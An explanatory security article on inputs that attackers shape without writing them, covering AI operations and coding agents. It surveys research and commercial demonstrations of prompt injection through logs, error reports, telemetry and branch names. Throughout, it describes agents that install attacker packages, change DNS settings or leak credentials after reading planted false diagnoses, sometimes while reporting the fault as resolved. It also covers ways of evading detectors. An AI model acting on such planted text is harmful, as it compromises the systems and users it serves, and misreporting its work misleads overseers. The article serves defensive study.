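# Inputs an attacker can shape without writing them: a security problem for AI agents

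## What it means to shape an input without writing it

An AI agent is a language model or other learned system that reads data, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Much of what an agent reads comes from sources its owner has good reason to trust, such as a server's error log, a product's average rating, a message from a real customer or the agent's own notes from last week. An attacker usually cannot edit these records, but can often do something that the trusted software or honest person then records. A *shaped input* is data that a trustworthy person or system records, but whose content, timing or existence an attacker can influence.

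The Berlin artist Simon Weckert demonstrated the idea with Google Maps. In February 2020, he published a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 smartphones through the city, including past Google's offices. (The Next Web dates the walk to the previous summer.) As the cart moved along an empty street, Google Maps changed the street from green to red, which indicates a traffic jam.

Google's traffic map combines the speeds of thousands of phones, according to a 2009 company announcement quoted in History of Information's *Displaying Crowdsourced Road Congestion Data on Google Maps*. A spokesperson confirmed in 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* that Google normally treats many phones running Maps in one place as proof of a jam. Weckert's phones each had their own SIM card and sent true positions and speeds, but Google's software wrongly inferred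 slow traffic from slow phones when there were no cars. Weckert said in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) that the phones may not have needed to be in navigation mode, which could be seen as posing as a driver, because Android phones share location data with Google anyway.

He had limited control over the map. A parked cart had no effect, so he had to keep moving, often up and down the same street. When a car using Maps drove past, the map showed normal traffic there again. It took him more than a year to borrow and rent enough phones, although Android Authority mentions that someone later repeated the trick with as few as 20.

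A case from April 2026 may have the same structure. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, reportedly settles its bets on the temperature in Paris by a single weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Euronews (2026), the reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April and crossed 22°C while other sources showed different figures, and one user who had bet on a high reading made almost €30,000. A second odd spike followed later that month. Météo-France, the national weather service, told NPR (2026) that it had complained to the airport police about possible tampering. The popular theories, a hair dryer or a lighter, were speculation, and the investigation was still open in late April. If somebody did warm the sensor, it still correctly measured the air around it. Because the bets depended on that sensor alone, no other thermometer's reading could correct the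 result, whereas a single passing car could undo Weckert's jam.

### How a record becomes an action

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent keeps a *context*, a text that begins with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools. The user adds a request. The language model reads the whole context and decides what to do next, such as opening a web page. The agent then calls the tool, which acts in the outside world, and adds the tool's response to the context. The model reads the longer context and decides again, until it judges the task complete.

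That context contains both instructions and observations, with no enforced boundary between them. *Prompt injection* is text in the data an agent reads that exploits this to make the agent pursue an attacker's aim. For example, an email might contain a sentence telling the agent to forward confidential messages, and the model may obey it as if the user had asked.

Two older ideas from computer security help describe what goes wrong. *Integrity* is the degree to which data is free from influence by untrusted parties. *Provenance* is the history of a piece of data, including where it came from and which sources influenced it, and a provenance label records some of that history. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, warns against inferring good integrity from a good label, because authentication establishes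 where data came from but not whether it is safe or correct. A cryptographic signature on the Paris reading would have proved that it came from the official sensor, but not that nobody had heated the sensor with a hair dryer.

Choi and colleagues divide the data in an agent's context into trusted data, which a tool generates by its own logic, and untrusted data, which attackers can control "directly or indirectly". For example, the sender field of an email is trusted and the body is untrusted. The number of requests a web server received in the last minute fits both descriptions, because the server computes it by its own logic but anyone can raise it by sending requests.

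### An operations agent for a web shop

Suppose a web shop leaves an AI agent in charge of its servers overnight. The agent reads the error log, the request counts, the product ratings and its own notes. It can block network addresses, change the shop's settings and install software. Similar systems exist. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that reads the activity logs of Amazon's cloud service and reconstructs suspected intrusions, but it writes reports for human analysts and takes no action itself.

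The attacker in this example has no password and cannot edit any of the shop's files, but can visit the site, buy things, rate them and send requests to the server, like any member of the public. Separating five degrees of control helps show how much influence this gives the attacker over what the agent reads.

An attacker has the most control when *writing a whole document*. For example, an unfamiliar error appears at checkout, and the agent searches the web for it and opens a help page written entirely by the attacker, including advice to install a certain package. Research on prompt injection usually assumes the attacker has this much control or a little less. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which the attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page.

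The next degree is *filling one field of a record that trusted software writes*. When a request fails, the shop's server writes a line to the error log. The server supplies the time, the visitor's network address and an error code. The visitor's browser supplies the name of the page it asked for and a short text identifying the browser, and a visitor who knows how can put almost anything in either. Manivannan and Alharthi divide the fields of Amazon's logs this way and call such logs "partly adversary authored", because the provider records the visitor's strings word for word. They conclude that any system that feeds log fields to a language model has opened a channel for prompt injection, and attacks through error logs do work this way. At this degree, the record still contains text the attacker wrote, even though trusted software wrote the record.

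The remaining degrees need no attacker-written text at all.

One way to shape an input without writing it is to *choose whether, when or how often a record appears*. An attacker who can't write to the shop's log can still add real errors to it by sending requests that fail. Suppose the attacker is on a mobile network where thousands of customers share one address, and repeatedly tries wrong passwords from there. The agent reads an accurate list of failed logins and blocks the address, so the other customers on that network can no longer reach the shop. The attacker can also choose when the errors start. If they start a minute after the shop changes a payment setting, the agent has a decent reason to blame the setting and reverse a good change.

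Manivannan and Alharthi ran into the effect of timing in their own tests. Their system groups events into one incident when they come from the same actor and no more than fifteen minutes separate them. It uses only the fields that Amazon itself fills in, so that an attacker cannot affect the grouping "by choosing what to write". In one of their ten scenarios, a script listed the contents of a storage area, waited twenty minutes, and then fetched a file. The agent treated the two halves as separate incidents and never joined them into one campaign. Every timestamp was correct. Restricting the system to trustworthy fields had closed off what an attacker could write, and left open what an attacker could do and when. (The researchers ran the script themselves, and it was the only scenario of the ten that the system failed to reconstruct completely.)

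An attacker can also change a summary by *moving a total or average*. Agents often see only the summary, not the underlying records. Suppose the shop agent removes any product with an average rating below 4 from the front page. A product has 40 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and a competitor arranges ten one-star ratings. The new average is (40 × 4.5 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 3.8, so the agent removes the product. If the product had started with 4,000 ratings at the same average, the ten new ones would have lowered it only to 4.49. In general, k new ratings of value x move an average m over n earlier ratings by k(x − m)/(n + k), so the attacker's influence depends heavily on how many other people have contributed ratings.

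Falsifying records can also change a summary, but this differs from causing real events that are then recorded accurately. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates, while an adversary submits forged reports of failure for the safe ones. The paper suggests comparing the events that the reporting program sent with the events that arrived, which would expose tampering in transit. But if an attacker actually ran the safe libraries under conditions where they failed, there would be no mismatch. Another of the paper's checks, which looks for a single source contributing most of the bad outcomes, might still catch this attacker, at least if the attacker had not spread the work over many accounts.

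The last degree is *inducing someone else, or the agent itself, to write the record*. For example, the attacker slows the shop down, and an honest customer writes in to complain, in their own words, that checkout is broken.

The agent's own notes are an especially awkward case. An attacker could flood the checkout with requests that cause errors. The agent tries one remedy after another, and eventually switches off the filter that keeps automated visitors out. The attacker notices that the filter is off and stops the flood. The agent correctly writes in its notes that the errors stopped when it turned the filter off. The next time errors appear, it reads the note and turns the filter off straight away. A provenance label on the note would correctly list the agent as its author, so it would not reveal the attacker's influence.

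Attackers have already used a cruder method to corrupt an AI system's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which a prompt injection in a web page or document put malicious instructions into the app's memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The attacker had written the stored text, and someone reading the memory file could have recognised it as hostile. The note about the filter, by contrast, looks ordinary because it records real experience.

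The attacker generally has less freedom further along these five degrees, but the degrees are not a ranking by danger. A request count cannot hold a sentence, so an attacker who inflates one can only push the agent towards things it already does when counts are high. This is *partial control*: the power to change some features of a record, or to choose among some of its values, without being able to set it freely. For an agent that only writes reports, partial control seems a much smaller problem than prompt injection, where the attacker can ask for anything. But the shop agent's ordinary responses include shutting out customers and disabling a filter, so an attacker who can trigger those on demand can do harm without being able to ask for anything else.

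### Why filtering does not help

Text that an attacker wrote can be hard to detect, but a defender who finds it can delete it. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) shows how well this defence can work and what it relies on. In the paper's leading example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant has 3.9 stars, a rival has 4.5, and the attacker controls only the descriptive tags on its own listing. If the tags tell the agent to ignore other restaurants, a guard that reviews the agent's proposed actions blocks the purchase. If they instead claim that the platform rates the restaurant at 4.9, the purchase goes through because the agent appears to be doing what the user wanted.

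The researchers' defence, PIPES, screens each field before the agent sees it. A restaurant's tags may describe its food but may not state or contradict the platform's rating, so PIPES removes any such claim. The researchers tested it against an attacker who could revise the text up to ten times after seeing the defence's reasoning. With Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, average attack success over six sets of tasks fell from 84.7% to 2.3%.

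That is a strong result against attackers who write. But PIPES compares the tags with numbers such as ratings, which it checks for format and then uses as the trusted reference. When Kariyappa and colleagues chose fields for the attacker to control in the restaurant and travel tasks, they left out numeric ones such as prices, partly because a number has no room for persuasive text. They did not test an attacker who raises the rating itself, but the design makes the outcome fairly predictable. If enough arranged reviews lift the restaurant's real average to 4.9, the average is accurate, so there is no claim to remove, and the trusted reference now favours the attacker. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that even a false value may pass if it suits its field, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more authoritative.

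Other work looks beyond hidden commands but doesn't quite address this problem. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can mislead an agent with biased or false information that contains no instructions, and proposes that agents check claims against outside evidence. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists sensor readings, memory entries, logs and user feedback among the places where an adversary can influence an AI system, but it defines an indirect attack as one where the attacker "modifies or places content" that the system later reads. Weckert placed no content on the map, and a fact-checker who examined his phones one at a time would have confirmed every report. Outside evidence helps when it bears on the conclusion, as the passing car did. Here it has to be evidence about traffic, because more evidence about the phones would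 only have made the jam look more certain.

The failed logins did happen, and if the shop agent discarded records like these, it might lose its only warning that a thief was guessing customers' passwords from that address. Staged and unstaged events can leave identical records, so a filter that looks only at the records can't tell them apart.

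## Attacker text inside logs and alerts

The web shop's error log, which contains parts of each failed request, is one kind of *telemetry*, the records a computer system keeps of its own operation. Telemetry also includes metrics, such as the number of errors per minute, and traces, which record the path of a single request from one program to the next.

Outsiders have long been able to put text into these records. In traditional *log injection*, an attacker might include a line break in a username so that the second half of the name looks like a separate, innocent event. Attackers often do this to hide a break-in from investigators, and strict rules about the format of log entries can prevent such forgeries. Those rules don't protect an AI agent that reads the log, because the attacker can leave the format intact and put a message for the agent in an ordinary field.

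### From a bad request to a bad repair

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes AIOpsDoom, a tool that automates this attack. It targets AIOps ("AI for IT operations") agents, which investigate faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. The attacker can only use the target's public website, and doesn't know which model runs the agent or which parts of a request are logged.

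In one run, the target was SocialNet, a demonstration social network, and the agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o. AIOpsDoom first listed the pages and forms on the site that accept input. Ordinary scanning tools can also identify a site's web server software, and the attacker uses such details to write a short text in two parts. In this run, the first part blamed the site's missing-page errors on a web server too old for its encryption settings. The second part recommended adding a particular source of software packages and upgrading the server from there. An attacker who controls that source can use it to install any code.

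AIOpsDoom then sent requests that were bound to fail, with the planted text in the fields it could fill. For example, it sent SocialNet a request to follow a user whose name was that text. No such user existed, so SocialNet logged an error containing the name. In all, 120 requests left the text in 29 records.

The same requests also started the agent by setting off an alert, which the researchers had configured to trigger at more than 100 failed requests in a minute. An attacker can trigger an alert like this without planting any text, but here the errors also made the planted diagnosis look right, because the site really was reporting a lot of missing pages.

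The agent checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use, then opened the web server's log, where it found the attacker's text. It reported that outdated server software was causing the errors and recommended the attacker's upgrade. It also looked up the server's exact version and included it in the report, although the attacker's text had not mentioned a version. This is a problem for anyone relying on human review, because an engineer who checked the version number would find it correct.

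Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack on three applications: SocialNet, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They used two agent designs, one of which supervises its own workflow and learns from past failures, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had one of three goals, which were to add a hostile software source, to downgrade a program to a version with known flaws, or to weaken a security setting. That makes 36 combinations, and five runs of each gave 180 trials. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. (A further model, o4-mini, judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.)

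The results depended partly on what each application recorded. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on SocialNet but 82% on the hotel site, where the only records an outsider could fill were traces containing web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, which garbled the message. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). It also worked without an alert. When the researchers had a GPT-4.1 agent inspect the three applications on a schedule, the agent adopted the planted repair in 11 of 15 runs.

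### Why a false diagnosis beats a blunt command

For comparison, the researchers collected ten standard prompt injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, from public sources. They attached the malicious repair to each and ran them against the combination that had been easiest to attack, but none succeeded. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures against whoever had sent it. In 42.9% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in the rest it ran out of steps.

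Standard injections tell the agent to abandon its task, which developers have trained recent models to refuse. The false diagnosis looks like help with the task, because an agent investigating a fault has to find a cause and a fix, and the planted text supplies both. Pasquini and colleagues call this *adversarial reward-hacking*, because the attacker leaves a shortcut to apparent success where the agent will find it. *CoER* (2026), a paper on defending agents by training them against an artificial attacker, similarly instructs that attacker to make planted text look like a necessary step in the agent's current task, because agents ignore text that seems unrelated to it.

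The comparison is imperfect because several of the ten standard injections are about novels, student theses or tabletop games, which a competent attacker probably wouldn't choose for a server log. Their failure shows that stock phrases don't work, but not whether the false diagnosis worked because it was relevant, sounded authoritative or matched the alert.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether text added to 120 malicious log entries could make GPT-4o-mini label them benign. An order to ignore previous instructions and answer "benign" never worked. A note that claimed to come from a security administrator and said the entry was already approved worked 68% of the time. Both texts told the model what to answer, so the presence of a command can't explain the difference. A believable reason for the command seems to matter more. Pandey and Bhujang had built a simulated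 analyst from older published findings, and it predicted that the blunt order would work 92% of the time.

An attacker who can write a long message into a log may still fail to control the agent that reads it. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reads its own logs when its owner asks for help with a problem. Anyone who could reach the assistant over the internet could write almost 14,800 characters into those logs, without a password, by putting them in the headers of a connection request. Eye Security's test message imitated the end of one log record and the start of another, with instructions in between. The agent warned of a possible prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers still fixed the flaw, which was sensible because a better-written message might have worked.

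Pasquini and colleagues point out that there is no legitimate reason for SocialNet's log to contain advice on repairing SocialNet. Such advice is a useful clue in their case, but not in every system. The version-control program Git often prints a suggested command with an error, and running it is usually right, so an agent that distrusted all advice in error messages would be worse at its job.

### Eight models and the commands they ran

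*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) is a larger comparison of models. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic records on Amazon's cloud service, including application logs, error reports and the output of automated software builds. Ten more records contained ordinary errors or resolved incidents, with no attack. Each model acted as a debugging agent that could read the records and run commands to fix problems. The test software intercepted the commands, so nothing was harmed. Shah ran each attack text and each harmless record five times per model, giving 160 trials with an attack and 50 without for each model.

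| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
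| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Disguise affected the results here too. In all five trials of each, GPT-4o resisted text labeled as a system override and obeyed text that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral 2 explained that the log documented the resolution, then granted the permissions the attacker wanted.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command. But in 31 trials it ran a different dangerous command, meaning one that matched a list of risky patterns such as changing access permissions or reading credentials. Shah explains that the model wrote these commands itself to investigate or repair the problem described in the record. Suppose a planted text claims that a service has lost its permissions and supplies a command to restore them. An agent might reject that command as suspicious but still believe the claim, and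 grant permissions with its own command.

Sonnet never behaved this way on harmless logs, which suggests that the planted text caused the behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the harmless records were not copies of the attacked ones with the attack removed. Some of the attacked records may have described incidents that were more likely to lead to risky repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attacked ones, so its 15.6% is weak evidence that the attack worked. Its 8.8% is stronger evidence, because those commands match the attacker's exactly.

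Noticing an attack did not always stop a model from helping with it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a planted command suspicious, deleted the web address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Shah also tested a version of the agent with two short sentences telling it to report its findings and not carry out any fixes. Llama 3.3 70B still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, while every other model fell below 2%. That is a large improvement, but these figures cover only commands. Someone reading the agent's report could still be given a false diagnosis and act on it.

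Smaller open models do badly without such help. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) planted text in the tickets, alerts and logs of a simulated computer network. Some of the planted texts were crude orders, and others cited a made-up approval, emergency or piece of vendor advice. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attacks. Various warnings and reminders in the prompt cut this to between 18% and 26%. Adding a second model call that judged the proposed action without seeing the planted text cut it to 10%.

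### Detectors that miss the planted text

Several companies sell or give away detectors that scan an agent's input for prompt injection. Shah ran four of them on the 32 attack texts. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught only one, the text presented as a system override. Google's Model Armor missed all 32. An open-source detector from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's guardrail did not inspect what an agent's tools return, so it never examined the logs.

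Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false diagnoses. Microsoft's detector and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of them. DataSentinel, a research system trained against attackers who adapt to it, did best but caught only 15%.

These failures have two plausible explanations, and both could be true. Pasquini and colleagues emphasise the content, since a claim that a server is out of date doesn't look like an attempt to override anything. Shah emphasises the setting. All the detectors in his test recognised the same attack texts when he removed the surrounding timestamps, service names and error messages. For his texts at least, the log format seems to be why the detectors missed them.

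An attacker can also evade a detector that checks one record at a time. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) split a single attack text across several log entries. Such a detector receives only fragments, but a model that reads the entries together can assemble the message. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time.

Shah reported the Model Armor failure to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of safety guardrails, however serious.

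### Demonstrations on commercial products

Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, has shown that these attacks work on products that many companies use. Its first demonstration, in June 2026, involved Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use Sentry include a public key so that visitors' browsers can send these reports, and anyone can copy the key and send a fake one.

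In *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Tenet formatted the invented error to look just like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with the unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the recommended command with all the developer's access rights. Tenet had an 85% success rate with popular coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed that the attack was possible on more than 100 real targets. Agents ran the command even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys.

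The attacker has more control here than in the SocialNet case, because the public key lets them write almost the whole record. SocialNet's own software selected which events to log and filled in most of each entry.

In August, Tenet presented three further attacks under the name GhostJacking at the security conference DEF CON. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes the one on Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block. The firewall blocks it and logs the text that normally identifies the visitor's browser. The attacker has written this text to look like a security scanner's finding about a fault in the target company's domain settings. Later, someone asks an agent to review the blocked requests. To fix the supposed fault, the agent changes the settings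 in a way that sends the company's web traffic and email to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says the agent then reports the issue as resolved.

This worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the same model that never ran a planted command in 160 of Shah's trials. Claude Code gives the model different instructions and tools, which may explain some of the difference, but the wording of the attacks may matter more. Shah wrote his texts in advance and did not revise them when they failed. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Tenet also ran a test in which one AI session wrote attacks against another. The attacking session learned from each refusal what wording the target would accept, and revised its text until the target complied.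 It's unclear whether the Cloudflare text came from this process. Either way, a good score on a fixed set of texts doesn't mean a model will resist an attacker who revises them after each refusal.

The attack on Datadog, which collects telemetry for other companies, resembled the one on Sentry. Tenet found over 2,700 exposed keys that let outsiders submit log entries. It used a log entry disguised as an urgent alert to make Claude Code run a command and reveal passwords for cloud services.

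The second Sentry attack involved both the coding agent Cursor and Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors. When Cursor asked Sentry about an error, Seer read the attacker's invented report and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor trusted the analysis and ran the malicious code. It might have been wary of a stranger's error message, but this diagnosis came from a service that the developer using Cursor had chosen to rely on. Checking who wrote the analysis would have identified only Seer.

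Sentry acknowledged Tenet's first report on the day it arrived but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", according to Forkast. It did block one string that Tenet was using. Sentry has a point, because browsers can't report errors without a publicly visible key, and a carefully invented error looks like a real one. But these limits make it harder to justify letting an agent act on the reports without a further check.

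An attack text can also carry its own supporting evidence. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Straiker on a mock coffee shop, whose agent repairs faults without asking anyone. The attacker tried to log in, entering a complete fake health alert as the username. The alert included a report that a monitoring program had stopped working, three invented measurements that agreed with one another, and a repair plan. The agent carried out the plan, which installed a program with access to the underlying machine. The attacker used this access to encrypt the shop's files and replace its website with a ransom demand. The agent then spent twenty minutes trying to restore the site, while the attacker's program undid each repair. Tighter limits on what the agent could install would have stopped this attack, even if the agent still took the alert to be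 real.

The newest commercial models named in these tests are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both available by April 2026. Arrucha doesn't name the coffee shop agent's model. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026), published on 30 November, reports the most recent test, which used three open models. An error message from Cypress, a tool for testing websites automatically, included a customer's note, and one of the three models acted on the note in 156 of 165 trials. This is good evidence that at least some models still had the weakness late in 2026, but these tests don't show how well the strongest current models would resist a plausible diagnosis.

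### Misleading a security analyst's assistant

Some assistants cannot repair anything. Security teams use them to search large volumes of logs for signs of an intrusion, and an intruder may want them to miss those signs. The intruder's requests appear in the logs, so a single request can carry both an attack on the website and a message to the assistant.

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini on three such jobs. When it labelled individual entries, a false claim of authority was the most effective attack. When it wrote summaries, planted text that imitated the end-of-log marker and then added a verdict of "benign" worked better. Without defences, this attack affected 96% of summaries. In one example, the log showed an unmistakable attempt to break into a database through a web form, but the summary described it as routine traffic. The model left out the attack or played it down but almost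 never explicitly labelled an affected entry as benign, so a check for explicit wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures. When the model recommended a response, the same trick led it to advise against acting on a real attack 39% of the time.

The researchers then added defences. Wrapping each field in tags, with a warning that the contents were untrusted, lowered the average success rate across all attacks and jobs from 26.6% to 17.3%. Combining the tags with a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%, and combining them with a restriction to a few fixed answers lowered it to 11.8%. But planted text can still influence which of the allowed answers a model picks. False claims of authority made the model mislabel 15% of malicious entries with tags alone, and 33% with tags and a restricted set of labels.

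Karanjai and colleagues found higher success rates using three commercial models and 12,847 log entries. Their attacks tried to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the assistant's output, and succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, firmer prompts and output checks reduced the rate to 8.4%, which may still be enough for an intruder who can send thousands of requests.

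### Removing the text with AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes everything an outsider could have written without trying to recognise whether it is hostile.

To prepare this defense, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's scanning and request-sending tools against their own system, but plants a harmless marker string where an attacker would put a false diagnosis. They then search all the telemetry for the marker. Any field that contains it is one that outsiders can fill. A language model writes a template for each type of record with such a field, separating the parts that the software supplies from the part that came from outside. To make the templates harder to evade, the model sees five versions of each record with different random characters in place of the marker.

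Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates before the agent sees it, and replaces the outside text with a neutral placeholder. If someone fails to log in with a long false diagnosis as their username, the agent sees an error about a failed login by "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in forty times. Human engineers can still read the original record.

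The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded.

This strong result depends on the defender finding every field that outsiders can fill. That is easier for the defender than for an attacker because the defender can read the source code, but an overlooked form would leave a gap. The records also need enough structure for a template to separate the parts. A language model wrote the templates, so Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them. AIOpsShield covers only telemetry, so it doesn't protect against a hostile web page or a malicious tool.

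The agent also has to work without the text that was removed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a November paper on agent security, repeats the finding that this kind of cleaning did not hurt normal performance. Pasquini and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of twelve repair tasks, and it succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is narrow because all twelve tasks involved either a wrongly configured network port or an unregistered database user, neither of which depends on what a visitor typed. If the web shop's checkout crashed whenever a customer's address contained an unusual character, an agent behind AIOpsShield would see that "Address#7" caused a crash but not the character itself, which was the only clue. Sentry's error reports would be an even harder case, since outsiders can write almost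 all of each report, and replacing their text would leave the agent with very little to read.

Even under ideal conditions, AIOpsShield leaves the attacker some influence. Marker strings reveal the fields that copy text from a request, but not those an outsider can affect only by choosing among a limited set of values, such as the network address a request comes from or the error code it produces. AIOpsShield passes those fields on as trusted. It also passes on the number and timing of the records, which the attacker can still choose. The attacker can even influence how the neutral names appear, by making one user seem to fail a thousand times or a thousand users seem to fail once each.

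The comparison with standard prompt injections hints at what this influence can do. When the agent ignored the planted text, it typically blamed the high number of errors and proposed a repair for that. But the researchers had set up SocialNet without any faults, and AIOpsDoom's requests had caused the errors. The experiment counted these runs as failed attacks because the agent did not choose the repair the attacker wanted, even though it had used an accurate error count to diagnose a fault that didn't exist.

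## Filenames, titles and package names chosen by an attacker

AIOpsShield can replace a username with "User#12" because an agent that repairs servers rarely needs the name. But a coding agent reads filenames to decide which file to open, and an agent that sorts bug reports learns much of what it needs from their titles.

Names attract less suspicion than other outside text because they appear in lists that trusted software produces. When an agent lists the contents of a folder, the operating system accurately reports which files exist and what they are called, but whoever created each file chose its name. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that anyone who writes or requests a file on Amazon's storage service chooses the name that goes into the log.

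### Filenames that a program reads as options

This problem is much older than AI agents. On Unix systems, people type commands into a *shell*, a program that interprets each line and starts other programs. If someone types `rm *`, the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the files in the current folder and passes them to `rm`, the delete command. But `rm` treats anything that starts with a hyphen as an option, including filenames.

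Juranic (2014), in *Back To The Future*, put a file named `-rf` in a folder. As an option, `-rf` tells `rm` to delete subfolders without asking. When he ran `rm` on the folder's contents, it deleted everything else, including three subfolders that it would normally have left alone. The `-rf` file remained because `rm` treated its name as an option instead of a file to delete.

Other programs have more dangerous options. When an administrator tried to assign some web files to one account, a planted filename made the command assign them to the attacker's account instead. Planted filenames also made an archiving program run the attacker's script with full administrator rights. Juranic attributes these problems to the shell combining filenames and options in a single channel. Only two of the 20 or so experienced people he asked knew of the danger, although Zalewski (2014) replied on the Full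 Disclosure mailing list that it had been public for a decade or two.

Someone on the list suggested that the shell should put quotation marks and backslashes around each name. Pennock (2014) objected that the shell interprets those marks itself, so `rm` would still receive a bare name starting with a hyphen. A better fix is to write `./` ("in this folder") before the asterisk, so that every name starts with `./` instead of a hyphen.

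### How a branch name became a command

In December 2024, an attacker used a name to compromise Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. Ultralytics develops its software on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes through a *pull request*. The proposed changes sit on a *branch*, a separate line of development that the proposer names. GitHub Actions automatically runs a project's scripts, called *workflows*, in response to events such as a new pull request.

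Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. The attacker created a branch whose name contained shell commands, and opened a pull request from it.
2. GitHub recorded the name accurately and started one of the project's workflows. This workflow had access to the project's secrets even though a stranger had triggered it.
3. One line of the workflow told Git to fetch the branch, with a placeholder for the branch's name. GitHub filled in the placeholder and passed the finished line to the shell.
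4. The shell received a single line of text with nothing to show where the name began or ended. It recognised the commands in the name and ran them.
5. Those commands fetched a script that stole access tokens and tampered with the *cache*, a store of files that later builds reuse.
6. The project's real release process used the tampered files and published version 8.3.41, which secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

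The malicious version appeared 78 minutes after the first pull request and stayed available for about twelve hours. A second malicious version followed the next day. Some users found out when Google's Colab service blocked their accounts for mining.

Ultralytics published through PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, which keeps signed records of how some packages were built. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), these records correctly showed that the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow. This helped investigators narrow their search, but a user who checked the records before installing would have found nothing wrong. Two days later, the attacker used an old token to publish two more versions directly. These had no such record, which was a clearer warning sign.

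The flaw was well known. Python Security's *Vulnerability in GitHub Actions workflow for PyPI* describes the same mistake in PyPI's own code in 2021. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported the flaw to Ultralytics in August 2024. The project fixed it that day but reintroduced it ten days later.

A year after the Ultralytics attack, which involved no AI agent, the same mistake turned up in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. BeyondTrust, a security company, found that Codex inserted branch names into a shell command when it set up a task. *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (2026) explains that an attacker who could write to a repository could use this to steal GitHub access tokens. The researchers also used special Unicode characters to hide the command in the branch name from the user, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI had fully fixed the flaw by 5 February 2026, with stricter input checks, shell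 escaping and tighter token controls, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*. Even a model that recognised every prompt injection would not have helped, because the shell ran the command without the model deciding anything.

### Titles that a language model obeys

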